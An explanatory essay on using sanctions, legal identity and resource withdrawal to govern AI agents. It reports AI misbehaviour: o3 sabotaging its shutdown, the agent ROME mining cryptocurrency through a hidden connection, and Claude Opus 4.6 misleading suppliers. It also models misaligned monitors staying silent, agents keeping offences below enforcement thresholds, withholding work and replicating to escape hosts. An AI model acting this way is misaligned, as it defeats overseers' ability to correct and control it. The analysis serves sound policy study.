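The company-like entity that Arbel and colleagues propose would make it unnecessary to count agents at all. They call it an *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp. It would work as follows:

1. A person registers the A-corp and appears in a public register as its owner. A sale takes effect only once the register records it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager the A-corp's private key, which works as a digital certificate. Anything signed with it counts legally as the A-corp's act.
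3. The manager can issue weaker keys to other agents. One copy might be able to spend up to $100, while another can look at network settings but not change them.
4. A bank or shop checks each signature against the register before it deals with an agent.
5. The A-corp owns its money and other property. If it breaks the law, a court can confiscate them.

In the home-internet case, every step would have left a signature. Investigators could follow the signatures from the deleted copy to the A-corp, whose property could still be confiscated. Like a shareholder in an ordinary company, the owner would normally lose no more than the A-corp was worth.

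This arrangement helps with thin identity. Arbel and colleagues expect it to produce thick identity too, without anyone having to study the agents' goals. Their argument starts from the resource constraint thesis. The manager needs the A-corp's property to get anything done, and the law will not help the manager if an agent misuses a key it was given. The manager therefore has reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest. Managers will sometimes choose badly, and the agents they trusted will then spend the A-corp's money on other goals until it can no longer pay for compute. The surviving A-corps should be those whose agents share goals, so a confiscation would set back only one set of goals.

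Human-run companies provide some support for this, since founders choose partners they trust and badly run firms go bankrupt. But nobody has built an A-corp. The register does not exist, although browsers already check websites' identities with similar certificates billions of times a day. The nearest legal precedent is in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise organisations that software helps to govern.

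### Shell companies, unregistered agents and divided copies

An agent could try to escape confiscation by doing its risky work through a second A-corp that owns almost nothing. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and minimum capital would discourage this, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. AT&T is a poor comparison because the worry is about agents that intend to break the law. Human criminals routinely use shell companies.

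A minimum capital requirement would have to be fairly high to deter misconduct. Suppose the trading agent sets up a shell A-corp with $500 to post the false reviews that bring in $6,000. If a court would confiscate both sums, the reviews are still profitable on average unless the chance of detection is above 92%. With $24,000 in the shell, a 20% chance would be enough to deter the agent, but few small, honest businesses could afford to set aside that much. If the $500 shell had already passed on the $6,000, the court could take only the $500. Courts can make owners pay when a company is a sham or holds too little money for the risks it takes, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily with A-corps. That would help, but it again relies on punishing people.

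Other agents would never register. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail, partly because some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They want the law to require credentials from agents and penalise businesses that do not check them. But people buying things for themselves would need no new credentials, so an agent that could pass for a person could do without them too. The trading agent already operates through accounts in a person's name.

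Copies with different goals are less of a problem, because the manager can limit what each copy can sign. A copy that wants to go to Copenhagen may not care if the A-corp loses its money, but the manager does and can withhold the copy's power to buy tickets. The sanction deters the copy only indirectly, by giving the manager a reason to supervise it. Conflict between the manager and the human owner is more serious. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who dislikes the AI's goals could take all the A-corp's money as dividends and close it down. A manager that expects this has little to lose by breaking the law.

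### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

An A-corp always has an owner. The dispute over Tornado Cash, the service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, shows what can happen when a government sanctions software without one. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in August 2022. According to Unlock Blockchain, the Treasury accused it of facilitating more than $7 billion in illicit transactions, including some for North Korean hackers. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) says the listing named the service's website and certain cryptocurrency addresses, and barred Americans from any dealings with it. Some of those addresses belonged to *smart contracts*, programs that run automatically on a network of computers.

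Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, arguing that the law lets it block only property and that smart contracts nobody can alter are not property. They lost in the first court but won on appeal in November 2024. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to update or delete the contracts. The appeal judges concluded that the contracts "are not property because they are not capable of being owned," in a passage quoted by the technology writer Molly White. The Treasury's own regulations define property to include contracts and services of any kind, but the court answered that everything on the Treasury's list is something people can own or have rights in, according to Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog.

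The ruling is narrow, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests it would not protect an organisation that keeps some control over its software. Most AI agents are under such control, since somebody can update them or turn them off.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against the people who built it. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

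The listing had also failed to cut off access. The judges noted that North Koreans could still withdraw their money because the contracts kept working for everyone. An AI agent without an owner would be easier to stop, because it needs a good deal of compute from a particular provider, while thousands of computers run a smart contract for anyone who sends a request. The chips and the building that houses them are certainly property. A government that could not sanction the agent could still penalise the company hosting it, if it could find that company.

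### When misaligned variants spread

Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to eliminate badly organised A-corps. But selection favours whatever keeps its resources, and an AI system can keep more by giving people less. Mohseni works out when this would let misaligned systems take over.

The model has two variants of an AI system, and each grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to people. A misaligned one leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *σ* of what it has. On average it loses *σq*. Misaligned variants therefore spread whenever

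*σq* < *x*.

Suppose *x* is 0.1, *q* is 0.5 and *σ* is 0.4. Out of every 100 units, an aligned variant keeps 90. A misaligned variant loses 40 half the time, so it keeps 80 on average and dies out.

Now suppose the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and misaligned monitors report nothing. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population, the chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − *z*).

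| Misaligned share | Chance of detection | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 84 | 90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 96 | 90 |

The tipping point is 1 − *x*/(*σq*), which is 50% when *q* is at its starting value of 0.5. Misaligned variants die out below the tipping point and take over above it. If monitors removed 80% of a misaligned variant's resources instead of 40%, the tipping point would rise to 75%. If aligned variants left people 20% instead of 10%, it would fall to zero, and even a few misaligned variants would spread.

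Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the AI population. Arbel and colleagues also hope that law-abiding A-corps would help to stop rogue ones, and Mohseni's recommendation is a reason for caution about this. Law-abiding A-corps might help, but only while there were enough of them.

The result depends on variants growing by keeping resources. In 2026, developers and customers mostly decide which models spread, and they can drop one that misbehaves. Mohseni counts dropping a model as a sanction too, so the condition is easier to meet than if account freezes and confiscations were the only penalties.

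### Punishing copies together

A court in Brazil ordered two identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test could not show which of them had fathered the child and neither would admit it. A cloud company that cannot tell which copy of an AI agent broke the law could likewise cut off every copy.

Mohseni's condition shows the appeal of cutting off every instance when one is caught. Suppose all eighteen instances in the home-internet case, the original agent and its copies, are misaligned. Each has a 2% chance of getting caught, and an instance that is cut off loses everything. If the company sanctions only the instances it catches, the group loses an average of 2% of its resources, far less than the 10% that aligned variants give up in the example above. If one detection is enough to cut off all eighteen, the average loss is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%, and misaligned variants stop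 spreading. This assumes that the company has an independent chance of catching each instance. Identical copies may well hide in the same way, so a company that misses one could miss them all, and the average loss would then be closer to 2%.

Collective punishment also makes sense if copies care about one another's success, as the second pair of twins did. There is a little evidence that some do. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also told models that they were the only copy and would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. They may have treated a surviving copy as a partial substitute, but the added sentence also made the shutdown sound more final, which might have been enough to change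 their behaviour.

Shared punishment mainly harms the copies that obey the law. If the other seventeen copies misbehave and each has a 2% chance of getting caught, an honest copy has a 29% chance of losing everything anyway, so it has less to gain from staying honest. People who rely on the honest copies lose out too. Sharing a punishment gives copies a reason to stop one another from breaking the law, but also a reason to help hide an offence once one of them has committed it. A sender could weaken the incentive to hide offences by sparing any copy that reports one.

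Punishing every instance of a model is much harder to defend. A business whose rival used an open-weight model could run the same model, break the law with it and get the rival cut off. Punishing only the copies that share an account avoids this, because outsiders cannot add a copy to the group without access to the account. It also fits how agents depend on resources, since copies that pay for compute from the same $50,000 will all stop if they lose it, whether or not they care about one another. An agent that expected this rule would have a reason to give each copy its own account, but a payment company could respond by treating accounts with the same owner as one.

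## What withholding resources costs the people who do it

The *sender's cost* is everything people lose by imposing a sanction, including lost output, the price of a replacement and harm to others who use the same system. Thompson's credibility condition compares this cost with the harm at stake, so when the cost is high, people would rather tolerate some harms than impose the sanction.

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI system to plan its routes. Replacing the system would take ten days, and the company would lose $2 million of output a day. If the system causes less than $20 million of harm, tolerating the harm is cheaper than sanctioning the system. Thompson accepts that the best amount of harm from AI may be more than zero, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much.

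The range widens as the company relies more on the system, and narrows when a replacement is ready.

| Situation | Days to replace | Lost output per day | Harms cheaper to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | $2 million | Below $20 million |
| The system takes on twice as much work | 10 | $4 million | Below $40 million |
| The staff who could plan routes by hand have left | 20 | $4 million | Below $80 million |
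| The company has a tested replacement | 1 | $4 million | Below $4 million |

A company deciding whether to impose a sanction should count all the harm the sanction would prevent, which may come from more than one incident. A system that does $5 million of damage a month will do $60 million in a year, so replacing it for $20 million is worthwhile. A company that weighed each incident separately would never replace it, and an AI system that could estimate the company's threshold for acting might keep each offence below it.

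### What Europe paid after 2022

Countries that sanctioned Russia over its invasion of Ukraine seem to have been hurt mainly by higher prices. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) compares 42 of them with an estimate of how each would have fared outside the coalition, based on countries that never sanctioned Russia. Relative to that estimate, prices rose about 7.5% from 2019–21 to 2022–24, with increases in 41 of the 42 countries. There was no robust evidence that national income per person fell.

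The 7.5% figure depends partly on the starting point. Prices in these countries had been below the estimate before 2022, and afterwards they averaged only 2.2% above it, a gap that could be due to chance. The figure also includes effects other than those of sanctions, because Russia was cutting its own energy exports and the war disrupted markets.

Sanctioning countries that had bought more Russian fuel relative to the size of their economies had larger price rises and slower growth. Where these imports were one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much countries typically differ), prices rose by an extra 2.2 percentage points and annual growth was almost 1 point lower.

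Ember's *Electrification key to Europe's energy security* (2025) puts the EU's gas crisis bill at €930 billion, which the news site Pulse explains is the amount paid above pre-crisis prices, out of about €1.8 trillion spent on imported fossil fuels. *National fiscal policy responses to the energy crisis* (2021, updated until 2023), by the think tank Bruegel, counts €651 billion that European governments set aside to protect consumers, including €158 billion in Germany. Colgan, Gard-Murray and Hinthorn (2023) estimate that Europe's extra costs, including government spending, had passed €1 trillion by the end of 2022. These figures overlap because subsidies paid part of the same bills. Prices had also begun to rise months before the invasion.

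Much of the cost to Europe of sanctioning Russia came from Russia withholding gas. The EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but kept buying gas. A sudden stop looked very expensive. EconPol Europe's *Stopping Russian Energy Imports Could Cost Germany 3 Percent* (2022) compared the possible loss with the 4.5% of output lost to the pandemic. Russia then cut most of its pipeline gas to Europe. An AI system that people depend on could do something similar by stopping work, or doing it badly, when it expects a sanction.

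### Harm to bystanders

In their 2024 survey, Felbermayr and colleagues link the near disappearance of complete trade embargoes to the collateral damage such embargoes can do, citing research on child deaths in Iraq. About 80% of sanctions regimes now restrict things like travel, finance or arms instead of trade.

The research on Iraq also gives reason for caution about estimates of deaths under sanctions. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated a famous survey in which child deaths appeared to double under sanctions.

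In the best-known recent study, published in *The Lancet Global Health*, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) analysed 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. They estimate that sanctions imposed by the United States or the EU without the UN caused about 564,000 deaths a year in 2012–21 (95% interval 368,000 to 761,000). The central estimate is 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries and more than five times the number of annual battle deaths.

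Countries often come under sanctions during a crisis that might raise death rates anyway. To account for this, Rodríguez and colleagues gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They also found that death rates rose after sanctions began but not before. This makes it less likely that the crises explain the whole rise, but it cannot rule out a cause they did not measure.

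Iran is hard to reconcile with the estimate. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, notes that Iran has been under some of the world's heaviest sanctions without a clear break in life expectancy. Majdzadeh does not conclude that the sanctions were harmless, because studies there keep finding problems with the price and supply of medicines. Families and the health system may have absorbed some of the harm before it appeared in death rates.

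The researchers also have a stake in the debate. Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela, and a think tank that opposes many American sanctions funded the work. Economists writing for Brookings disputed an earlier study, co-written by Weisbrot, which estimated that sanctions had caused more than 40,000 deaths in Venezuela. They argued that much of the country's decline had begun before the sanctions. Their criticism was of that study, not the newer one, which uses much broader data. The 2025 estimate is good evidence that broad sanctions can kill many people, but the exact number is doubtful.

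*Targeted sanctions*, also called smart sanctions, aim at particular people, companies or sectors to spare everyone else. Some evidence suggests they do. In Rodríguez and colleagues' data, economic sanctions were associated with higher death rates in at least six of seven age groups, while sanctions on weapons were associated with higher rates in only two. UN sanctions, which since the 1990s have mostly tried to limit harm to civilians, had no detectable effect, though Rodríguez and colleagues caution that the data cannot rule out a substantial one.

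A narrow sanction can still do great harm if it removes something essential. Think Global Health describes a study of 88 cuts in aid to poorer countries, a measure that many people consider milder than a trade embargo. Deaths among mothers rose by an average of 6.4%, and deaths among children under five by 3.6%. Felbermayr and colleagues treat whether targeted sanctions achieve their goals as a separate question.

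Freezing one agent's account is about as targeted as a sanction can be, while suspending a model that a hospital also uses is closer to an embargo. Banks and suppliers can broaden even a targeted sanction by overcomplying, or refusing lawful business to avoid the risk of penalties. Overcompliance has kept permitted medicines out of Iran. A payment company facing fines for serving banned AI agents might likewise drop every customer that uses any AI agent.

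### Outages as evidence

Nobody has yet sanctioned an AI system on which whole industries rely, but accidental outages give some idea of the cost. On 20 October 2025, two automated systems at Amazon's cloud division tried to update the same data at once, according to Actuarial Review. Programs in its Northern Virginia data centres could no longer find one another. The outage lasted 15 hours, according to *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025). Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) identifies the first 2 hours and 36 minutes as the worst.

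An Amazon Web Services outage cut off service to about 70,000 organisations and probably hit technology and financial companies hardest, according to Insurance Business' *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M*. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million, or about $33 million to $43 million an hour. At that rate, closing the same data centres for a day to stop one dangerous agent would cost US companies $800 million to $1 billion.

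Customers bore most of the losses. Insurance Journal (2025) reported an estimate of insured losses between $38 million and $581 million, with the low end more likely. Coyer and Alafriz found that contracts gave customers little relief, and that insurance often starts to pay only after a waiting period. A cloud company that shut down a service on purpose might also pass most of the cost to its customers, which could make its threat credible even where carrying it out would do more harm than good.

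The losses have since grown. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that a Microsoft outage and other recent failures cost the United States more than $6 billion.

The cost of an outage is only a rough guide to the cost of a sanction. An outage comes without warning and affects every customer, which makes it more expensive than cutting off one agent. But customers who expect the service to return within hours will usually wait, whereas they would look for another supplier if it were gone for good. The hourly loss should therefore fall over time where substitutes exist, though it could rise for a factory that runs out of parts.

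### Use and reliance

Italy came closer to a deliberate test in 2023, when its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes Kreitmeir and Raschky's (2024) study of 36,000 software developers. Experienced developers were no less productive overall, though slightly slower at simple tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. The ban came only months after ChatGPT's release, so few people had reorganised their work around the tool.

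By the end of 2024, AI was helping to write about 30% of the functions (small units of a program) that American developers contributed, according to another study in *AI and jobs*, but it raised their output by only an estimated 2.4%. If the estimate is right, losing AI would have reduced these developers' output by about 2%, because they could have written most of those functions themselves.

Employers who withhold coding agents may lose some of their developers' output. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two such agents, reviews earlier research in which the effect on developers' output ranges from nothing to 40% more completed changes. At the top of that range, taking the agents away would cut output by 29%. The loss could be larger if developers had forgotten how to do the work or their employer had hired fewer of them.

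Businesses in general had adopted AI agents less extensively by late 2025. In a McKinsey survey that November, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with them. An organisation that is still experimenting can usually return to its old methods within a day or so.

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes AI as embedded in power grids, finance, health care, logistics and defence. In some of these sectors, lost output is a poor measure of the cost of withdrawing AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. The update did not involve AI, but a hospital that relied on an AI system to schedule surgery or read scans could face the same delays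 if someone withdrew that system.

### Owners, investors and users

The people who would lose from a sanction are often easier to organise than those it would protect. Suppose the route-planning system does $30 million of harm, spread over three million people who lose $10 each. Replacing it would cost $20 million, leaving a net gain of $10 million. But the company would bear the whole cost and could afford to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write to a politician over $10. Rios and colleagues review research that finds the same pattern between states, where concentrated losses lead to lobbying, evasion and demands for exemptions.

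In 2018 the United States sanctioned Rusal, a Russian company that made about 6% of the world's aluminium, and then backed down. The price of aluminium rose by roughly 30% within two weeks, and manufacturers in Europe and America complained. The Treasury repeatedly postponed the deadline for ending business with Rusal, and lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after the company's main owner agreed to give up control. His concession makes the sanctions a partial success, but the postponements began long before he made it. An AI company with a similar share of its market would have much the same protection from sanctions.

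Users can resist too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many people objected, even though they had the newer model.

Governments also have to consider investors. Just Security reports that the United States attracted $159 billion in private AI investment in 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that computing equipment and software made up about 4% of US output in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of its growth. A finance minister might reasonably worry about how investors would react to the first sanction on a widely used model, even though sanctioning one system would not end this spending.

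### When a sanction is cheap

Most AI agents are much less important than this. The trading agent makes its owner $4,000 a month, so if another model could take over the business in three days, the interruption would cost about $400. False reviews that bring in $6,000 a month almost certainly do more than $400 of damage to rival sellers. The range of unpunished harms is a serious problem mainly for systems that many people use or that do critical work.

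Even an important system may have a close substitute. Developers compete to offer similar models, and software can often switch between them with modest changes. This competition makes a sanction less disruptive for those who impose it, although competition between cloud companies makes it easier for an agent to escape. The best case for a sender is when a rival model is ready to take over, because the target loses all its work while its users lose very little. But the rival must not depend on the same infrastructure. Two models from different companies would both have failed in October 2025 if they had run only in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres.

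Going back to an earlier version of the same model is simpler, since that version probably works with the customer's existing software. But it may have the same fault, particularly if both versions learned it from the same training data, and it may not be available. On 23 November 2026, requests to Claude models from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 produced errors for 1 hour and 18 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic reported that other Claude models were also affected, so a customer with an older one in reserve might have lost access to both.

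A sender can also slow a system instead of stopping it. If the delivery company halved its system's compute, it could keep planning the most valuable routes and might lose $600,000 a day instead of $2 million, or $6 million over ten days. Slowing is also milder for the AI system, so it suits minor offences. After a serious offence, it gives the company time to prepare a replacement system.

### Preparing for a cut-off

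The delivery company could pay for a standby system and test it regularly. If this cut the replacement time from ten days to one, it would save $18 million each time the company had to switch. If the company expected to switch once every five years, it would save an average of $3.6 million a year, so it should pay up to that much each year for the standby. The standby would also help during ordinary outages.

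Companies will probably prepare too little if nobody requires it. A backup makes the threat of a sanction more believable, which protects everyone the AI system might harm, but the company considers only its own savings. Countries faced a similar problem with oil, and after the 1973 crisis they set up the International Energy Agency, whose members must now hold emergency reserves equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports. Just Security proposes comparable agreements on AI, so that a country could keep its access if a foreign supplier cut it off. Regulators could also require hospitals and grid operators to work without their main AI system for one day a year, so that staff would keep the necessary skills and learn what they could no longer do without it.

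Governments are already preparing for foreign suppliers to withdraw their services. France's defence ministry, for example, has hired the French company Mistral to build a system that keeps military intelligence on French servers. But this would make cutting off a misbehaving AI system less disruptive only if a second system could do the same work.

Like other preparations to withhold resources, keeping a standby could lead the AI system to expect replacement however it behaves. The delivery company could reduce this problem by stating in advance which offences would make it switch systems, and by returning work to the main system after each test.

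## Whether AI systems can already pay their own way

The trading agent earns more than its compute costs, but as of late 2026 there was very little evidence of real agents doing so. People who say that AI agents now have money may mean that agents can make payments, control the keys to a wallet, earn more than they cost to run, or buy compute without using a person's account. By late 2026, many agents could make payments, some controlled their own wallet keys, and a few services sold compute to customers they could not identify.

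### How agents pay

Most of the public evidence about payments concerns *x402*, a standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after 402, a web server code for "Payment Required" that had rarely been used. An agent asks a server for something, such as live data or an answer from an AI model, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin and repeats the request. A *facilitator*, usually a company, then records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger, and pays the network fee.

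Developers typically put an allowance in an agent's wallet and let the agent spend it without their approval for each purchase (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). The analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% were for less than 10 cents, so the fee on a card payment could exceed the price.

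### Why the published volumes differ

The value of these payments is much harder to establish. The table compares figures from *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (Bitquery, 2026), *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and *Agentic payments from the ground up* (Visa).

| Source | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
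| Bitquery | $2.59 billion in August 2026 | Every payment on five blockchains that uses the same kind of signature |
| Hodge | $52.7 million since May 2025 | Payments through known x402 facilitators on three blockchains |
| Ling and colleagues | $44.1 million, September 2025 to June 2026 | Payments through known facilitators on Base |
| Visa | $15.0 million since May 2025 | An adjusted total that leaves some payments out |
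| Hodge | $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025 | Payments that look like an AI agent's |

Bitquery's total is so large because it includes payments from other businesses that use the same kind of signature. One program that moves stablecoins between blockchains accounted for 88% of the money. The total on Base depends just as much on which payments are counted. Ling and colleagues counted $44.1 million, but would have counted $772 million if they had included payments outside the known facilitators.

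Even the narrower totals include a lot of money that circulates within the same wallet or among linked wallets. Because the facilitator covers the fee, someone who wants a service to look popular can pay themselves millions of times for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues calculate that all 136.7 million payments in their study cost the facilitators about $356,000 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each. They traced where the wallets' money came from and found that 21% of payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of these may be legitimate bookkeeping by a company that runs wallets for many customers, but they aren't evidence that anyone outside the group wanted to buy something. That leaves at most $20.3 million of independent trade, of which only about $188,000 can be shown to have reached a service in the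 public catalogue.

Four Pillars (2026), a cryptocurrency research firm, is more optimistic. It cites data showing that artificial payments fell from around 90% of the total early on to between 20% and 30%. This may not contradict the other study, since counting only people trading with themselves would give a share close to 21%.

An ordinary script leaves the same record on a blockchain as an AI agent, so nobody can count the agents directly. Hodge, who writes for the analysis firm TRM Labs, removed about half the volume as self-payment or otherwise suspicious, then looked for wallets that made small payments of varying size. On that basis, Hodge attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value to agents. This method would miss an agent that repeatedly buys one service at the same price, so the true share could be higher. By these estimates, agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month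 through x402, about as much as the trading agent alone spends on compute.

### Who holds the keys

An agent can spend from a wallet without controlling it. Coinbase offers a wallet that lets an agent hold stablecoins, trade and pay for services, but keeps the private keys on its own systems. It also checks every transfer against the US sanctions list and blocks any matches. The owner can cap what the agent spends in a session or a single transaction, according to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*. Circle's *Agent Wallets* describes an arrangement in which the user keeps custody and the agent never has access to the key. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has announced wallets in which the account owner limits each agent's spending.

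With any of these products, a person can stop the agent's spending without its cooperation. Circle can also intervene by freezing USDC, the stablecoin it issues. The x402 payment system lets software do without a bank but relies heavily on Circle, since by Hodge's count 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC.

An agent could avoid Circle by generating its own key and saving in bitcoin. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models open-ended decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases and bitcoin as a long-term store of value in 79%. The institute promotes bitcoin, and the models had nothing at stake. Still, agents that acted on this preference would hold savings that no issuer can freeze.

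An AI agent with its own wallet would still depend on whoever runs the computer that stores the wallet's key. Dutch AI Agency (2026) runs an experiment in which AI agents have to survive on the money in their wallet, whose key is stored on one laptop. On 2 May 2026 the wallet held $113.89, enough for about 113 days at the project's rate of spending. Two days later the money had gone to another address, and less than a tenth of a cent was left.

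Some AI systems have received a lot of money but still depend on a person to hold it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. Fans sent it cryptocurrency too, and its holdings passed $1 million that autumn. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallets.

### Agents that stop when the money runs out

A few developers have built agents that run only as long as they can pay. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, describes the Automaton, a free template for such agents from a project called Conway. An Automaton checks its wallet regularly, economises when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. Its creator, who goes by Sigil, sums up the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The setup program asks for the creator's address and generates a new wallet, which starts empty, so someone has to put in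 the first money.

*Can an AI agent pay for itself?* (2026), an application for a research grant, describes another agent that earned far less than it cost to run. Its owner, who wrote the application, gave it a server and $21.50 in stablecoins in August 2026 and told it to pay for itself. A month later it had $22.61. The server cost about $10 a day, so the agent's $1.11 of income covered less than half a per cent of its costs.

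The agent did good work. It entered 50 competitions for paid tasks, had no entry rejected and won twice, once against 128 people. But it never sold anything. The owner then checked about 15,000 services that others had listed for agents to buy and found that the median service earned two cents a month. The owner points out that one agent's failure cannot show that agents in general cannot earn a living.

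*79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, a post by an agent that blogs as samiopenlife, describes a similar but more expensive case. A person funded the agent at $30 a day. One platform suspended its account, another rejected all its bids, and within 40 days all five of its ways of earning had failed.

Running costs vary widely. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions one system that costs about a dollar an hour, or roughly $730 a month if it runs continuously. The median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, according to Bitquery. Many of those sellers were probably abandoned experiments, since fewer than 6% of July's sellers took in any money in August. But about 1,300 made at least ten sales in July, and roughly three quarters of these were still trading a month later.

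Finding customers may now be harder than doing the work. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since, but the agent that had 50 entries accepted still earned almost nothing.

### Shops run by agents

Agents have done better when people supplied the premises and customers, but one still lost money. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

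Newer Claude models took over for a second phase with better tools and more locations, and by December 2025 the weeks of losses had largely stopped. But a machine at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 after journalists talked the agent into giving away its stock.

In Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. It also found that Opus 4.6 had misled suppliers and promised a refund that it never paid. Some of an agent's profit may therefore come from conduct that sanctions would be meant to stop.

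Real premises add costs that a simulated machine does not have. In spring 2026, the Associated Press reported on a café in Stockholm where Andon Labs had put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge. The café had taken in about $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on setup, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the café could eventually make a profit. Even a profitable shop would be self-financing only if its margin also covered the agent's compute.

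### Buying compute without an account

Most large cloud companies want a named customer with a payment card. Conway sells servers and access to AI models for stablecoins, with no account or identity check. However, Christopher cautioned in February 2026 that nobody had verified that this worked at scale. *The AI Agent Economy Onchain* (Sawinyh, 2026) describes ClawRouter, which lets an agent pay per request for access to more than 30 models, also without an account. Sawinyh also writes that agents have used bitcoin to rent servers for copies of themselves, but offers no evidence for this.

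Conway requires no account from its customers but may still need accounts of its own. According to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, Conway's agents reach AI models through a Conway server that holds all the access keys. If so, a model's developer could cut every Conway agent off from that model by closing Conway's account. Sigil, who buys physical servers for the service, could presumably turn them off.

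Decentralised networks, in which many owners rent out chips through shared software, make it harder to cut off the supply of compute by closing one company. But they are small and depend heavily on subsidies. Wu reports that Chutes, part of the Bittensor network, pays chip owners 20 to 40 times as much in tokens as it earns from customers. Another network, io.net, lists 327,000 devices, of which only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. If the subsidies ended, prices would probably rise, and an agent that had been covering its costs might no longer be able to.

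Qu and colleagues point out that a host can shut down a self-funding agent however much money it has. To escape this, the agent would have to start copies on new hosts faster than anyone could shut them down, and keep adapting as cloud companies changed their rules.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2025 that the models it tested could rent compute from cloud companies on their own but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. In December 2025 it reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60% of its tests of the skills needed for self-replication, though it thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. METR, another organisation that tests AI models, concluded in November 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by replicating outside human control. Much more capable models have come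 out since, so these results are weak evidence that current ones would fail.

At least one agent has tried to turn compute into money without being asked. Researchers linked to Alibaba found that ROME, an agent they were training, had used some of their chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, neither of which its tasks required. Alibaba's security systems detected the unusual activity, and it is unclear whether the mining earned anything. But mining needs no customers, so it could help an agent with access to somebody else's chips that cannot find anyone to buy its work.

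### The self-financing condition

An agent funds itself, in Qu and colleagues' definition, when its expected revenue covers the cost of running its model, renting servers, using tools, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. A sanction makes this harder, because it can reduce the agent's income and raise its costs at the same time. If compute is the agent's only large expense, it is *self-financing* when

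*r* ≥ *c*(1 + *m*).

Here *r* is the monthly income that the sender cannot reach, *c* is the normal monthly cost of compute, and *m* is the evasion markup, written as a fraction.

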